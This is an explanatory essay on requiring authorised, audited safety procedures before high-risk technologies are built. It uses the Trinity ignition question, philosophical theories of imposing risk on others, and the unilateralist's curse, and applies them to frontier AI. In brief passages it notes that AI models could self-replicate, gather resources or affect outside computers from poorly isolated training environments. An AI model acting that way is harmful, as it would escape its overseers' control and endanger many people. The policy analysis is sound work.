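# Requiring Publicly Authorised, Auditable Safety Procedures Before High-Risk Technologies Are Built

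## What it means to require safety before building

A prior safety requirement is a rule that a developer, whether a company, a laboratory or a state body, must satisfy stated safety procedures before building a technology, not only before selling or releasing it. Such rules are proposed for high-risk technologies, those whose failure or misuse could severely harm many people outside the project. Nuclear reactors and engineered organisms are older examples, but most of the present argument is about frontier AI models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Fuller versions of the proposal also require that the public authorise the procedures and that people independent of the developer can check whether it followed them.

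Many of the difficulties with such a rule were already present in July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, exploded its first device in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert. Three years earlier, some of the project's physicists had asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They studied the question, judged ignition very unlikely and went ahead without any public body having a say.

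### The ignition question at Trinity

In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the air around it far beyond any temperature previously known on Earth. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread. The group also considered fusion between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

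Whether the reaction spreads depends on a balance between two rates. Fusion gives energy to the nuclei, the nuclei pass some of it to electrons, and the hot electrons radiate it away as X-rays. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy leaves the heated region. The physicists expressed the balance as a "safety factor" at a given temperature *T*:

*S(T)* = rate of energy loss by radiation ÷ rate of energy production by fusion

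The fire can sustain itself only if *S* falls below 1. *Manhattan District History*, the official account of the Los Alamos laboratory (Hawkins, 1961), describes early calculations in which the physicists assumed that only the most energetic reaction would occur and that nuclei would react as readily as theory allowed. Even so, at a temperature of three million electron volts, or about 35 billion degrees, losses exceeded gains by a factor of 60. Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, wrote in a public explanation eight months after the test that the air around a real bomb would reach roughly one million degrees (Bethe, 1946).

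The weak point was the lack of measurements. Robert Oppenheimer, who was directing the bomb work, took Teller's worry to his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home in Michigan. They concluded that they needed further experiments to rule out a runaway reaction (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). During the war, an accelerator operating in secret at the University of Notre Dame supplied data on energy loss (Wiescher, *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*). But nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse until the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did so with an accelerator built for the purpose. For security reasons, nobody had told them directly why the data mattered. They found a lower probability of fusion than Teller's group had assumed.

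Later writers sometimes get the order of events wrong. The best-known call for more research comes from a classified report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, the year after the test. They concluded that energy losses always exceed gains. But they found it "disquieting" that the safety factor fell to about 1.6 at a temperature just above ten million electron volts, which no bomb then under consideration could reach, and they called further work "highly desirable". Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats that call as a doubt that the project overrode at Trinity, although the report was written after the test. In July 1945, the physicists had calculated a large safety margin, but they had wanted experiments since 1942 and one measurement was missing.

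How much doubt people still had depended on their position in the project. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" before the test that nothing of the kind would happen. He added that Compton had not seen his calculations, or Konopinski's better ones, and kept worrying.

### What such a rule has to settle

Suppose a legislature had wanted to require that the Trinity test be shown to be safe before it took place. It would have had to decide what the project owed to other people, who could authorise the risk, how much risk to allow, what would count as showing safety, who would check, and what to do if a developer refused to comply.

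A duty must be established first, because without one there is nothing to enforce. Risk imposition means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. If the Trinity nuclear test could have ignited the atmosphere, it would have exposed everyone alive to that risk. Physicists now know that it could not have. One view is that the test therefore wronged nobody in this respect; another is that the people in charge should answer for what they knew at the time, which was less than physicists know now. It is also disputed whether they needed the consent of the people they exposed.

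Even a thorough safety check does not settle who is entitled to act on it. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that it was arguably not for a single nation, "let alone a handful of scientists", to decide for humanity that the checking had been good enough. Public authorisation is approval through a procedure that the people exposed to the risk have good reason to accept as a legitimate way of deciding for them. An elected government does not guarantee this. The United States had one in 1945, but most of the people concerned lived in other countries, and the project was kept secret from nearly all Americans too.

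An acceptable-risk limit is the highest probability of a stated harm at which a project may go ahead. A risk figure for the Trinity test surfaced only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview with Compton. She wrote that he had approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Horgan notes in an addendum that Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. Even if Buck's figure was right, it is a poor substitute for a limit, which should be set before the calculation so that everyone knows which result would stop the project.

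The physicists came closest to modern practice in the way they argued for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The ignition calculations had a definite claim, a physical argument for it and deliberately pessimistic assumptions wherever knowledge was lacking. They also applied to particular bombs. Bethe thought that any conceivable improved bomb would probably be safe too, but he wrote that a detailed study of its features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it. The most direct experiment, exploding a bomb in air, was also the dangerous act, so evidence gathered beforehand had to come from theory and smaller experiments. The project carried out only some of those experiments.

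In an audit, someone independent of the developer checks whether the developer's safety claims are true and its procedures were followed. The Trinity test had no audit. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and that the physicists had reason to want a favourable answer because the bomb promised their country a great advantage. He observes that an ordinary academic paper gets more outside scrutiny. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did appoint a committee of five to review the laboratory's programme in 1943, but one member, the Harvard physicist J. H. Van Vleck, had been at the Berkeley meeting the summer before, as Hawkins records. Ord suggests that the project could have set up a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding, and a separate group of physicists to analyse the problem afresh. Both would probably have improved the decision,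 but neither would have been an audit in this sense if Groves had chosen the members and received their findings.

Enforcement raises a different problem, because other countries were also working on nuclear weapons. If Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German test would have been just as dangerous as an American one. German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a chain reaction would stay under control. Severe penalties in one country would have given no protection against a test in the other, so the drafters would have had to consider which countries the rule covered as well as how severe its penalties were.

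### Rules on development and rules on deployment

Development means building a system. For AI this is mainly training, the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data. Deployment means putting the system to use, inside or outside the company. Companies can reasonably leave the safety check for many products until just before sale, because an unsold product and its dangers stay in the factory.

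A law that governed only the use of the bomb in war would not have covered the Trinity test, which was part of the bomb's development. Ord stresses that this single test could have brought on the disaster before the project had faced any public scrutiny.

AI models can also cause harm before they reach customers. A company can use a new model to work on its own software and research as soon as training ends, and may give it access to internal systems that no customer would get. Legislators could write a deployment rule that covers internal use, but such a rule would apply too late to prevent harms during training. Developers now train many models partly by letting them run code and use software tools, so a model in a poorly isolated training environment could affect outside computers.

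A technology can also be stolen before it is deployed, and a rule that applies only at release does not protect against that. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed detailed knowledge of the implosion design to the Soviet Union, but the Soviets still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could use it. A trained AI model is a set of files. Someone who copies them needs suitable computers to run the model but does not have to repeat the training, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

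A regulator who intervenes before training begins has no finished model to examine. It has to judge a forecast based on the developer's plans, safeguards and tests of smaller models. An early rule may also hold up projects that would have turned out harmless. Waiting until the model exists allows direct tests, but these are also incomplete because, as Häggström notes, people have kept finding new capabilities in frontier models for many months after release.

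A rule on development also needs a trigger that officials can apply before they know what a model can do. Some current AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Developers can estimate this amount before training, but it is a rough guide to danger, since two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ a good deal in what they can do.

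Even careful writers can confuse building a technology with deploying it. Häggström compares Trinity with OpenAI's 2023 release of its language model GPT-4. In the model's technical report, OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but said the question needed further research. The company then released it. Häggström argues that developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before deployment. But GPT-4 had already been built when OpenAI wrote its assessment. A training run, or the first trial of a new model inside the company, would be a closer counterpart to Trinity.

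### The range of views

Positions on high-risk technologies range from very permissive to very strict. Under free development with liability, developers build what they choose and pay for any harm they cause, and supporters expect this liability to make them careful. Mandatory disclosure also requires developers to tell the authorities or the public what they are building, what dangers they have found and what precautions they are taking, but they don't need permission to build. With compulsory audits, an independent examiner also checks whether those statements are true. Prior approval goes further, since work may not start until a regulator approves it. The strictest position is prohibition until safety is shown, which bars everyone from building the technology until someone convincingly demonstrates that it can be built safely. These positions can be combined. For example, a legislature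 could require disclosure from every large developer and prior approval only for the riskiest projects.

A large difference between these positions is who bears the burden of proof. Under liability, an injured person normally has to show that the developer caused the harm, whereas under prior approval or prohibition, the developer has to show that the project is safe enough. Placing the burden on the developer is close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, calls this reversal of the burden of proof the principle's most controversial part.

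It also sets out the objections of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He finds the principle "hopelessly vague" because it gives no guidance on how much precaution is enough. He also finds it incoherent because stopping a technology can do harm too, such as by delaying a vaccine, and the principle leaves out that harm. An acceptable-risk limit would partly answer the first objection by putting a number on "safe enough", but it would not by itself answer the second, because whoever sets the number still has to decide how much weight to give the benefits people would lose. Sunstein says the cases among the most difficult are those in which a technology offers significant benefits, the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can specify its probability. Ethics Unwrapped places AI in that group.

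## Whether developers may expose others to risk without their consent

People may start most projects without first showing that the projects are safe, so placing the burden of proof on a developer needs a justification. Supporters of a prior safety requirement usually argue on moral grounds that a developer of a high-risk technology exposes people to a chance of serious harm without their consent, and owes them something before it goes ahead. Philosophers disagree about what it owes, and the answer affects the kind of rule a legislature should write. Liability may be most of what is needed if compensation after an accident is enough, but if it is not, there is a case for stopping some projects before they begin.

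### Paying for harm instead of asking permission

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pictured a person's rights as a boundary around them. He asked whether crossing that boundary without permission is always forbidden, or is allowed as long as whoever crosses it compensates the victim. He defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

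Nozick gave several reasons against letting people do anything to others as long as they compensate them afterwards. One is that whoever acts would keep all the gain. Suppose a company would pay up to $1,000 for permission to do something to a neighbour, and the neighbour would accept anything above $200. If they negotiated, they would settle somewhere in between, but if the company may act first and compensate later, it pays $200 and keeps the whole $800 surplus.

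Another reason is fear. A man may think that $2,000 fully makes up for a broken arm, but if a stranger tells him "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do", he will still spend the month afraid. The stranger could compensate the people he attacks, but not everyone else who feared him. Nozick concluded that the law may forbid acts that spread fear in this way, even when the attacker would pay in full. He added that money cannot compensate for some injuries, and that people often cannot know in advance whether they will be able to pay for the harm they cause. These last two points matter most for high-risk technologies, which could kill many people and cause damages that exceed everything the developer owns.

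Nozick thinks it would also be a mistake to ban every act that infringes someone's rights without their prior consent. Sometimes nobody can tell beforehand who the victim will be, or finding out would take more effort than the act is worth. A complete ban would give up great benefits and punish people for accidents.

He saw three possible rules for acts that only risk harm. The law could forbid the act, allow it if the person acting pays anyone harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. He thought paying everyone was fairer than relying on people to tolerate each other's risks, but enormously cumbersome. He also admitted that his own tradition had no principled way to decide which risks are too great. It holds that stealing a penny violates someone's rights, so it cannot easily dismiss a risk just because the expected harm is small.

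Nozick also considered whether people should be compensated when the law forbids them to do something risky. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, those who are safer as a result may have to make up for the disadvantage, since that person might never have hurt anyone. But he denied that residents near a factory must compensate its owner for not being allowed to use a very risky, though efficient, process. On that reasoning, an AI company would have a weak claim to compensation for profits lost when a safety rule stopped it from training a dangerous model.

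### A right against risk itself

Exposing someone to a risk can seem wrong even when it causes neither fear nor injury. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping victim, the chamber is empty and the victim never finds out. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, points out that this looks like a violation of the victim's rights. No amount of enjoyment for the player could justify it, a bystander could use force to prevent it and the state could punish it. The natural explanation is that people have a right against being put at risk, in addition to their right against being harmed.

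Almost everything people do carries some risk to others. Making toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour, though the chance is perhaps one in billions. Driving is far more dangerous. If nothing could justify infringing the right against risk, both would be forbidden. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

One repair is to say that people have a right only against risks above a threshold probability. Smith gives two kinds of case against this. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and a man picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. If he spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger, the risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold but seems no more acceptable than ordinary Russian roulette.

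In the other case, which Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each have a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those two figures protects the neighbour and nobody on the river. But if the million risks are independent, the probability that somebody comes to harm is

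1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

so the rule steers him towards the choice that is far more likely to hurt someone. A developer whose product reaches hundreds of millions of people is in much the same position as the man at the river. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, raises a more basic objection: nobody has proposed a credible way to derive the threshold from the right, and it is implausible to set one without considering the benefits of the activity.

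McCarthy's own solution was to keep a right against every risk, however small, but to deny that it is absolute. If I fall suddenly ill and can save my life only by taking some of your medicine without asking, I infringe your property rights, but I may do it. Similarly, a person who makes toast infringes the neighbours' rights, but has a good enough reason. Smith objects that this makes rights very easy to override, since a mere wish for toast would outweigh them. It also doesn't explain why low-risk roulette is morally worse than making toast. McCarthy said that the gunman intends to create a risk and the person making toast does not. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who accepts a slice of toast from someone else in return for playing low-risk roulette on a stranger. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the gunman's. Smith's own solution is to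 judge risk by what is normal as well as by what is probable. A toaster fire needs some fault to explain it, but the loaded chamber coming up does not.

Those who accept that rights against risk can be outweighed often add a duty to compensate, but this raises Nozick's problem again. If everyone exposed to a risk must be compensated, a person who makes toast owes the whole street a tiny sum every morning for the slight risk of fire. If only the injured must be compensated, a man who sleeps while someone plays Russian roulette on him is owed nothing when the chamber is empty, although the right against risk was meant to protect him.

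Even generous payment may not replace consent. Hayenhjelm argues in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* that a victim who would be equally content with no harm or with harm plus payment has still not consented to the harm. Similarly, a voter who has read only one candidate's programme may prefer that candidate for now, but nobody else may cast her vote on that basis. Hayenhjelm also imagines a bully who pays his victim in full after each offence, and quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's complaint that compensation then becomes merely "a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends".

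### Fair exchange and the trouble with individual consent

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with a more modest claim, that everyone has a *prima facie* right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Driving can pass this test because people endangered by other drivers also gain from being able to travel and receive goods by road. Low-risk roulette fails it, however small the chance of harm, because a sleeping stranger gains nothing from such a practice.

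To pass Hansson's test, a developer would have to show that the arrangement is good for each person it endangers, not just that its total benefit is large. That is plausible for a patient whose treatment depends on new AI tools. It is harder to show for a subsistence farmer who will never use a frontier AI model, though she may gain indirectly from better vaccines or crops.

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, doubts that fair exchange can justify even ordinary driving, because pedestrians and cyclists who do not drive impose no comparable risk in return. Supporters can widen the exchange to include all the different risks that people impose on one another, but then it is difficult to check whether those risks balance.

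Doctors need a patient's informed consent before an operation, but Hansson argues that this model does not carry over to decisions that affect large groups, because nobody can list precisely who is affected and each of those people would hold a veto. Häggström accepts the resulting dilemma. If everyone has a veto, projects that affect many people become practically impossible. If they don't, some people face a risk that they have refused, so "informed consent" is the wrong name for it.

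Hansson thinks the most important problem with informed consent is that it limits people to accepting or rejecting a finished proposal, when they should have a part in working out the alternatives. A public vote on whether to release a finished AI model would have the same problem, because the company would already have decided what to build and how.

Although AI companies cannot get consent from every person, Häggström thinks they still need democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole.

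### Terms that each person could accept

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, requires that people be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time and do not add them up. They therefore hold that it is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his objection is much stronger than any one of theirs.

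Contractualists have to decide when to measure a person's objection to a risk. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) imagines ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts.

On the *ex ante* view, contractualists consider each person's position before anyone knows who will be hit. Each person can object only to a very small risk, and this objection is weaker than a traveller's objection to a ban on flying, so contractualists permit air travel. On the *ex post* view, they consider the position somebody will foreseeably be in afterwards. About ten people are expected to be injured, and the probability that nobody will be is only about one in 22,000. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm or suffer a similar injury, and that person's objection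 outweighs any traveller's, so air travel has to stop unless the injured can be compensated.

Endörfer then supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for an injury. Two schemes have the same expected cost:

| Scheme | Each of the ten million people exposed receives | Each injured person also receives | Expected total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment for the risk | $0.50 | $0 | $5 million |
| Payment for the injury | $0 | $500,000 | $5 million |

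Before the accident, the two schemes are worth the same to a person who cares only about average outcomes, so *ex ante* contractualists have no reason to insist on compensation for injuries. Endörfer calls this callous, because Jeb, an Amish farmer in the example, could lose his arm in his own field and be told that he was owed nothing beyond the fifty cents he had already received.

Defenders can reply that most people dislike risk and would prefer the insurance to the fifty cents. That seems right when the two cost the same. But Endörfer answers that the same people must be willing to give up the insurance for some larger sum, perhaps $10,000. Jeb would then have no further claim, whatever happened to him. The reply therefore works against the fifty-cent scheme but doesn't answer the underlying objection.

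Endörfer prefers the *ex post* view, which becomes less strict once victims can be compensated. Planes may fly if Jeb actually receives $500,000 and the money makes good his loss. If the debris would kill him, no payment can do that, and the activity must normally stop unless stopping it would cause more deaths. Ambulances, for example, may speed through traffic if they are expected to kill one pedestrian and save two patients. Critics find this view far too demanding, since construction and ordinary road traffic also foreseeably kill people. Endörfer accepts many of these restrictions and suggests that perhaps planes should not fly over houses.

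### The developer's freedom and other people's safety

Steigleder gives more weight to the rights of the person who takes the risk. His theory draws on Immanuel Kant and on the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, who tried to derive rights from the nature of action. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard freedom and well-being as things they need, and must therefore claim rights to them against other people. Everyone else who acts can make the same claim for the same reason, so consistency requires granting it to them too. Steigleder uses this framework without defending the claim that anyone who rejects it contradicts themselves.

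If you have a duty not to damage my health, then an act that might damage it might breach that duty. My right not to be harmed therefore implies a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm without sufficient reason. An act can violate this right even if the danger turns out not to be real. Steigleder describes a man who picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at someone and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, but he still acts wrongly, because a reasonable person would have to assume that it might be loaded. This supports the view that the people in charge of the Trinity test should be held responsible on the basis of what they knew at the time.

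However, a ban on all risky acts would violate the rights of the people who want to act. Steigleder therefore treats some risks as generally permitted, including risks of minor and temporary harm, risks of damage that the person responsible can and will pay for, and risks of serious injury to individuals that the person can reliably control, as in careful driving. He treats other risks as generally forbidden, including any risk of harm to a great many people, even if it appears controllable. A developer of a high-risk technology therefore cannot justify the risk as a careful driver can, by showing that it is under control.

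Developing a technology that puts others at risk would need one of three exceptions. The first is consent, which is impossible to obtain in practice when billions of people are affected. The second is an emergency in which more important rights might be at stake, but Steigleder limits this to specific situations and excludes permanent practices. The third, which he calls normative inevitability, covers risky practices that protect people from greater risks when there is no safe way to do so. It requires that everyone exposed be better protected overall and that the community act as an insurer for those who are hurt.

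An AI developer could try to use this last exception by arguing, for example, that only advanced AI will protect people against future pandemics. It would have to show that no safer technology could provide this protection, and that the protection would reach those who bear the risk. Steigleder concedes that the criterion is hard to apply and open to abuse. That is a serious weakness if the developer applies the criterion itself.

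### Weighing everyone's benefits

Consequentialists judge acts by their expected results for everyone, so they need neither a risk threshold nor a special right against risk. Making toast is fine because the expected harm is minute, and low-risk Russian roulette is wrong because it endangers someone for no worthwhile benefit. In regulation, this approach usually means cost-benefit analysis, under which developers should add precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. If a company spends $10 million to avoid $4 million of expected injuries, it uses $6 million that could have done more good elsewhere. Consequentialists also count the harm of delaying a useful technology, as Sunstein does when he objects to the precautionary principle.

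Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, rejects the view of many American legal scholars that cost-benefit analysis is the only rational approach to risk. One person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater gain later, but when a society makes the same trade, some people get the gain and others get the injuries. Keating also thinks that harms and benefits differ in kind, because death and disability damage people's ability to pursue almost any aim, while most benefits help only with particular ones. Avoiding serious harm should therefore take priority, even if this somewhat reduces total welfare.

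Some American laws already put safety first. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires "reasonable certainty" that pesticide residues on food will do no harm, regardless of the cost. Other laws require companies to cut a risk as far as they can without destroying the activity that causes it. These laws show that legislators can write such rules, though a consequentialist would say they sometimes waste money.

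In practice, consequentialists may be very strict about catastrophic risks. Häggström calculates that if a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. He considers this an enormous death toll for a single product, but he does not think the calculation alone settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of vast losses.

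### When nobody would be left to compensate

Nobody could be compensated after human extinction. Nozick wrote that if the law allows an act only on condition of a payment nobody can make, it in effect forbids the act. For ordinary risks of death, he suggested that people could get round this by selling a company, while still alive, the right to any compensation due to their estate. But after an extinction there would be no estates to receive the money and no company to collect it. Developers could still pay everyone in advance, but a payment that people cannot refuse is open to Hayenhjelm's objection.

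*Ex post* contractualism could ground aircraft over a few expected deaths, yet it may, oddly, be more lenient about a far larger expected loss from extinction. Endörfer limits the strict treatment to foreseeable harm, meaning harm that at least one person will almost certainly suffer. The risks to people under flight paths are spread across many separate accidents, so someone will almost certainly be killed. A risk of extinction is concentrated in a single event that would kill everyone. If a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 80 million, but there is a 99% chance of no victims. The harm is therefore not foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, and *ex post* contractualists may discount it.

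*Ex ante* contractualists would still object to the 1% project, because each person's risk of death is 10,000 times the risk of injury under the flight path. A dying patient might accept that risk for a cure, but a healthy child would have strong grounds to reject it. If the risk were one in a million, each person's complaint would be small, and a modest benefit to each might be enough to justify the risk. These contractualists do not add the complaints together, so they would not count the 8,000 expected deaths against the project as a consequentialist would.

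Consequentialists can also count the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. On that estimate, even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström finds this argument reasonable but unnecessary, because the deaths of people now alive are reason enough to act.

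Exposing everyone equally to a danger makes a system more equitable, but to pass Hansson's test the system must also work to the advantage of each person in it. Steigleder gives catastrophic risks special weight and prefers preventive measures that are somewhat too strong to ones that are too weak, unless the measures themselves could cause a catastrophe.

### The taxi at the bridge

Häggström tests these intuitions with an imagined taxi ride. You are travelling with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström, writing in August 2025, compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to decide whether to release the company's GPT-5 model.

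He names three differences between the cases and thinks that all of them call for more restraint from Altman:

- The taxi passenger knows the probability of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for an AI catastrophe.
- The stakes are far larger for AI, with eight billion lives at risk instead of four.
- The driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked few or none of the people he may be endangering.

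The lack of permission is the clearest of these. On the unknown probability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk contrasts failure rates taken from long experience of a component with experts' estimates for a new type, which need constant updating. Estimates for a new AI model are of the second, less reliable kind. But an uncertain risk may be smaller or larger than people fear, so uncertainty supports restraint only if underestimating the risk is much worse than overestimating it. This is plausibly true of extinction, since nobody could correct the mistake.

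The difference in stakes is less one-sided than Häggström suggests. He grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and AI could save lives. The taxi case is persuasive partly because the benefit is trivial. If the driver were rushing a dying passenger to hospital, a 1% risk might be worth taking, at least if everyone agreed. The comparison therefore works best against developers who cannot point to a comparably serious benefit, or who could get the same benefit by waiting until they have made their technology safer.

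### Where the theories agree and where they part

Under all of these theories, a developer may impose some risks without permission from everyone exposed, but it may create a serious danger only for a reason that takes those people into account. When the danger is mass death, a promise of compensation is not such a reason.

These positions differ most on whose gains count. For a consequentialist, large benefits to some people can outweigh a risk to others. Hansson and Steigleder require that the people at risk be better off themselves, and contractualists ask whether any single person has a stronger objection than anyone else. A project that would make a few countries much richer while endangering everyone might pass the consequentialist test and fail the others.

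The case for acting before a technology is built holds whichever side of that dispute is right. A consequentialist cannot judge a project without estimating its dangers and benefits, and Hansson and Steigleder also need to know who would bear the risk and who would gain. If the harm could occur during development, the developer needs this information before development starts. The theories therefore support a duty to investigate and justify the risk beforehand more strongly than they support a general ban on risky projects.

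## Why a developer's own judgement may not be enough

Few outsiders know as much about a new reactor or AI model as the people building it, so a developer could accept a duty to investigate and justify its risks and still claim to be the best judge of whether it has done so. But even a well-meaning developer can be wrong about its own project, and the danger grows when several developers each decide for themselves.

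### When the most optimistic developer decides

Suppose any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen study the idea and conclude that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, affecting the whole world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several actors can launch a project alone, the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens, and that actor is also the most likely to have overestimated its value. Many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin did so in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and they destroyed large areas of farmland.

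In their model, each of *N* actors estimates a project's value to the world, and each estimate contains a random error. If the project is in fact harmful, each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. When the errors are independent, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If ten developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one builds it. With twenty developers, that chance rises to 64%.

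The developers in this model are unselfish and unbiased. They underestimate the project's value as often as they overestimate it, but only the overestimates lead to action. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the true value, while its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that the danger is greater if developers also lean towards optimism, because even a single developer might then go ahead with a very bad project.

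Developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 40% if their errors are independent and 5% if they always make the same mistakes. An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a flaw in a shared test misleads all ten, and that other, independent errors bring each developer's total chance of error to 5%. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is then about 28%.

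Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make majority voting less effective as a remedy. If the errors were independent, the chance that six or more of the ten developers would wrongly approve the project would be about three in a million. With the shared flaw, it is 2%. Majority voting can tolerate some correlation, but it cannot correct a mistake that every voter makes. If AI companies all relied on the same kind of test, their agreement that a model is safe is weak evidence, and an outside examiner would add most by using a different kind.

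### Deferring to the group

A developer that understands the unilateralist's curse can partly correct for it on its own by demanding stronger evidence when more developers could undertake the same project. In one version of the model, a lone developer should proceed whenever its estimate of the project's value is above zero, but each of four developers should proceed only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. However, a developer can seldom reduce a project's value to a single number, and may not know how many others are considering the project.

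Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone until the bias disappears. One way to follow it is to "comply in action, defy in thought". A developer may still believe its project is safe, but it leaves the decision to an existing law or a vote.

It is not obvious who should vote. If only those able to build the technology vote, the voters will tend to be optimists, because anyone who thought it too dangerous to pursue never acquired the ability. Such a vote would also exclude the millions of people whom the project might affect.

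The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a project. If ten regulators all had to approve a beneficial project, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be about a 40% chance that the project would be blocked. The argument therefore supports a joint decision rather than more vetoes.

A common objection is that progress has often depended on people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most officials who could have done so presumably thought it wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others, and calls a general principle of conformity a drag on progress. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also accept that the curse may have done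 some good in the past by offsetting strong pressure to conform.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives a better guide to when the problem matters. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if she is probably too optimistic, because later testing exists to catch her mistake. With such checks, society can benefit from people's overconfidence. Armstrong thinks extra caution is needed for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three groups. On this view, requiring safety procedures before a technology is built would give developers the kind of check the chemist already has, and they could then more safely be bold in their thinking.

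### Developers who assess their own experiments

Developers also have money, careers and reputations at stake, which the model leaves out. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, by the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), examines American government agencies that decide whether their own research is safe. Its cases include NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft and a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that critics feared might destroy the Earth. Federal regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But the Department of Energy, which owns Brookhaven, started the collider based on a safety report that accepted a much looser limit for the risk to everyone.

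Johnson partly attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when other people bear some of the harm. His example is the astronaut Mike Mullane, who was on the upper deck of the space shuttle *Atlantis* as it began its return to Earth. Mullane had promised to go down to his seat before the forces grew too strong, but he stayed to watch the glowing re-entry through the windows until he collapsed on the floor. His seat was nearest the escape hatch, which he was supposed to open in an emergency, so he endangered the rest of the crew as well as himself for a view he thought was worth it. Similarly, AI executives who would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else may still accept a gamble that is bad for the world, because they would receive far more of the gains.

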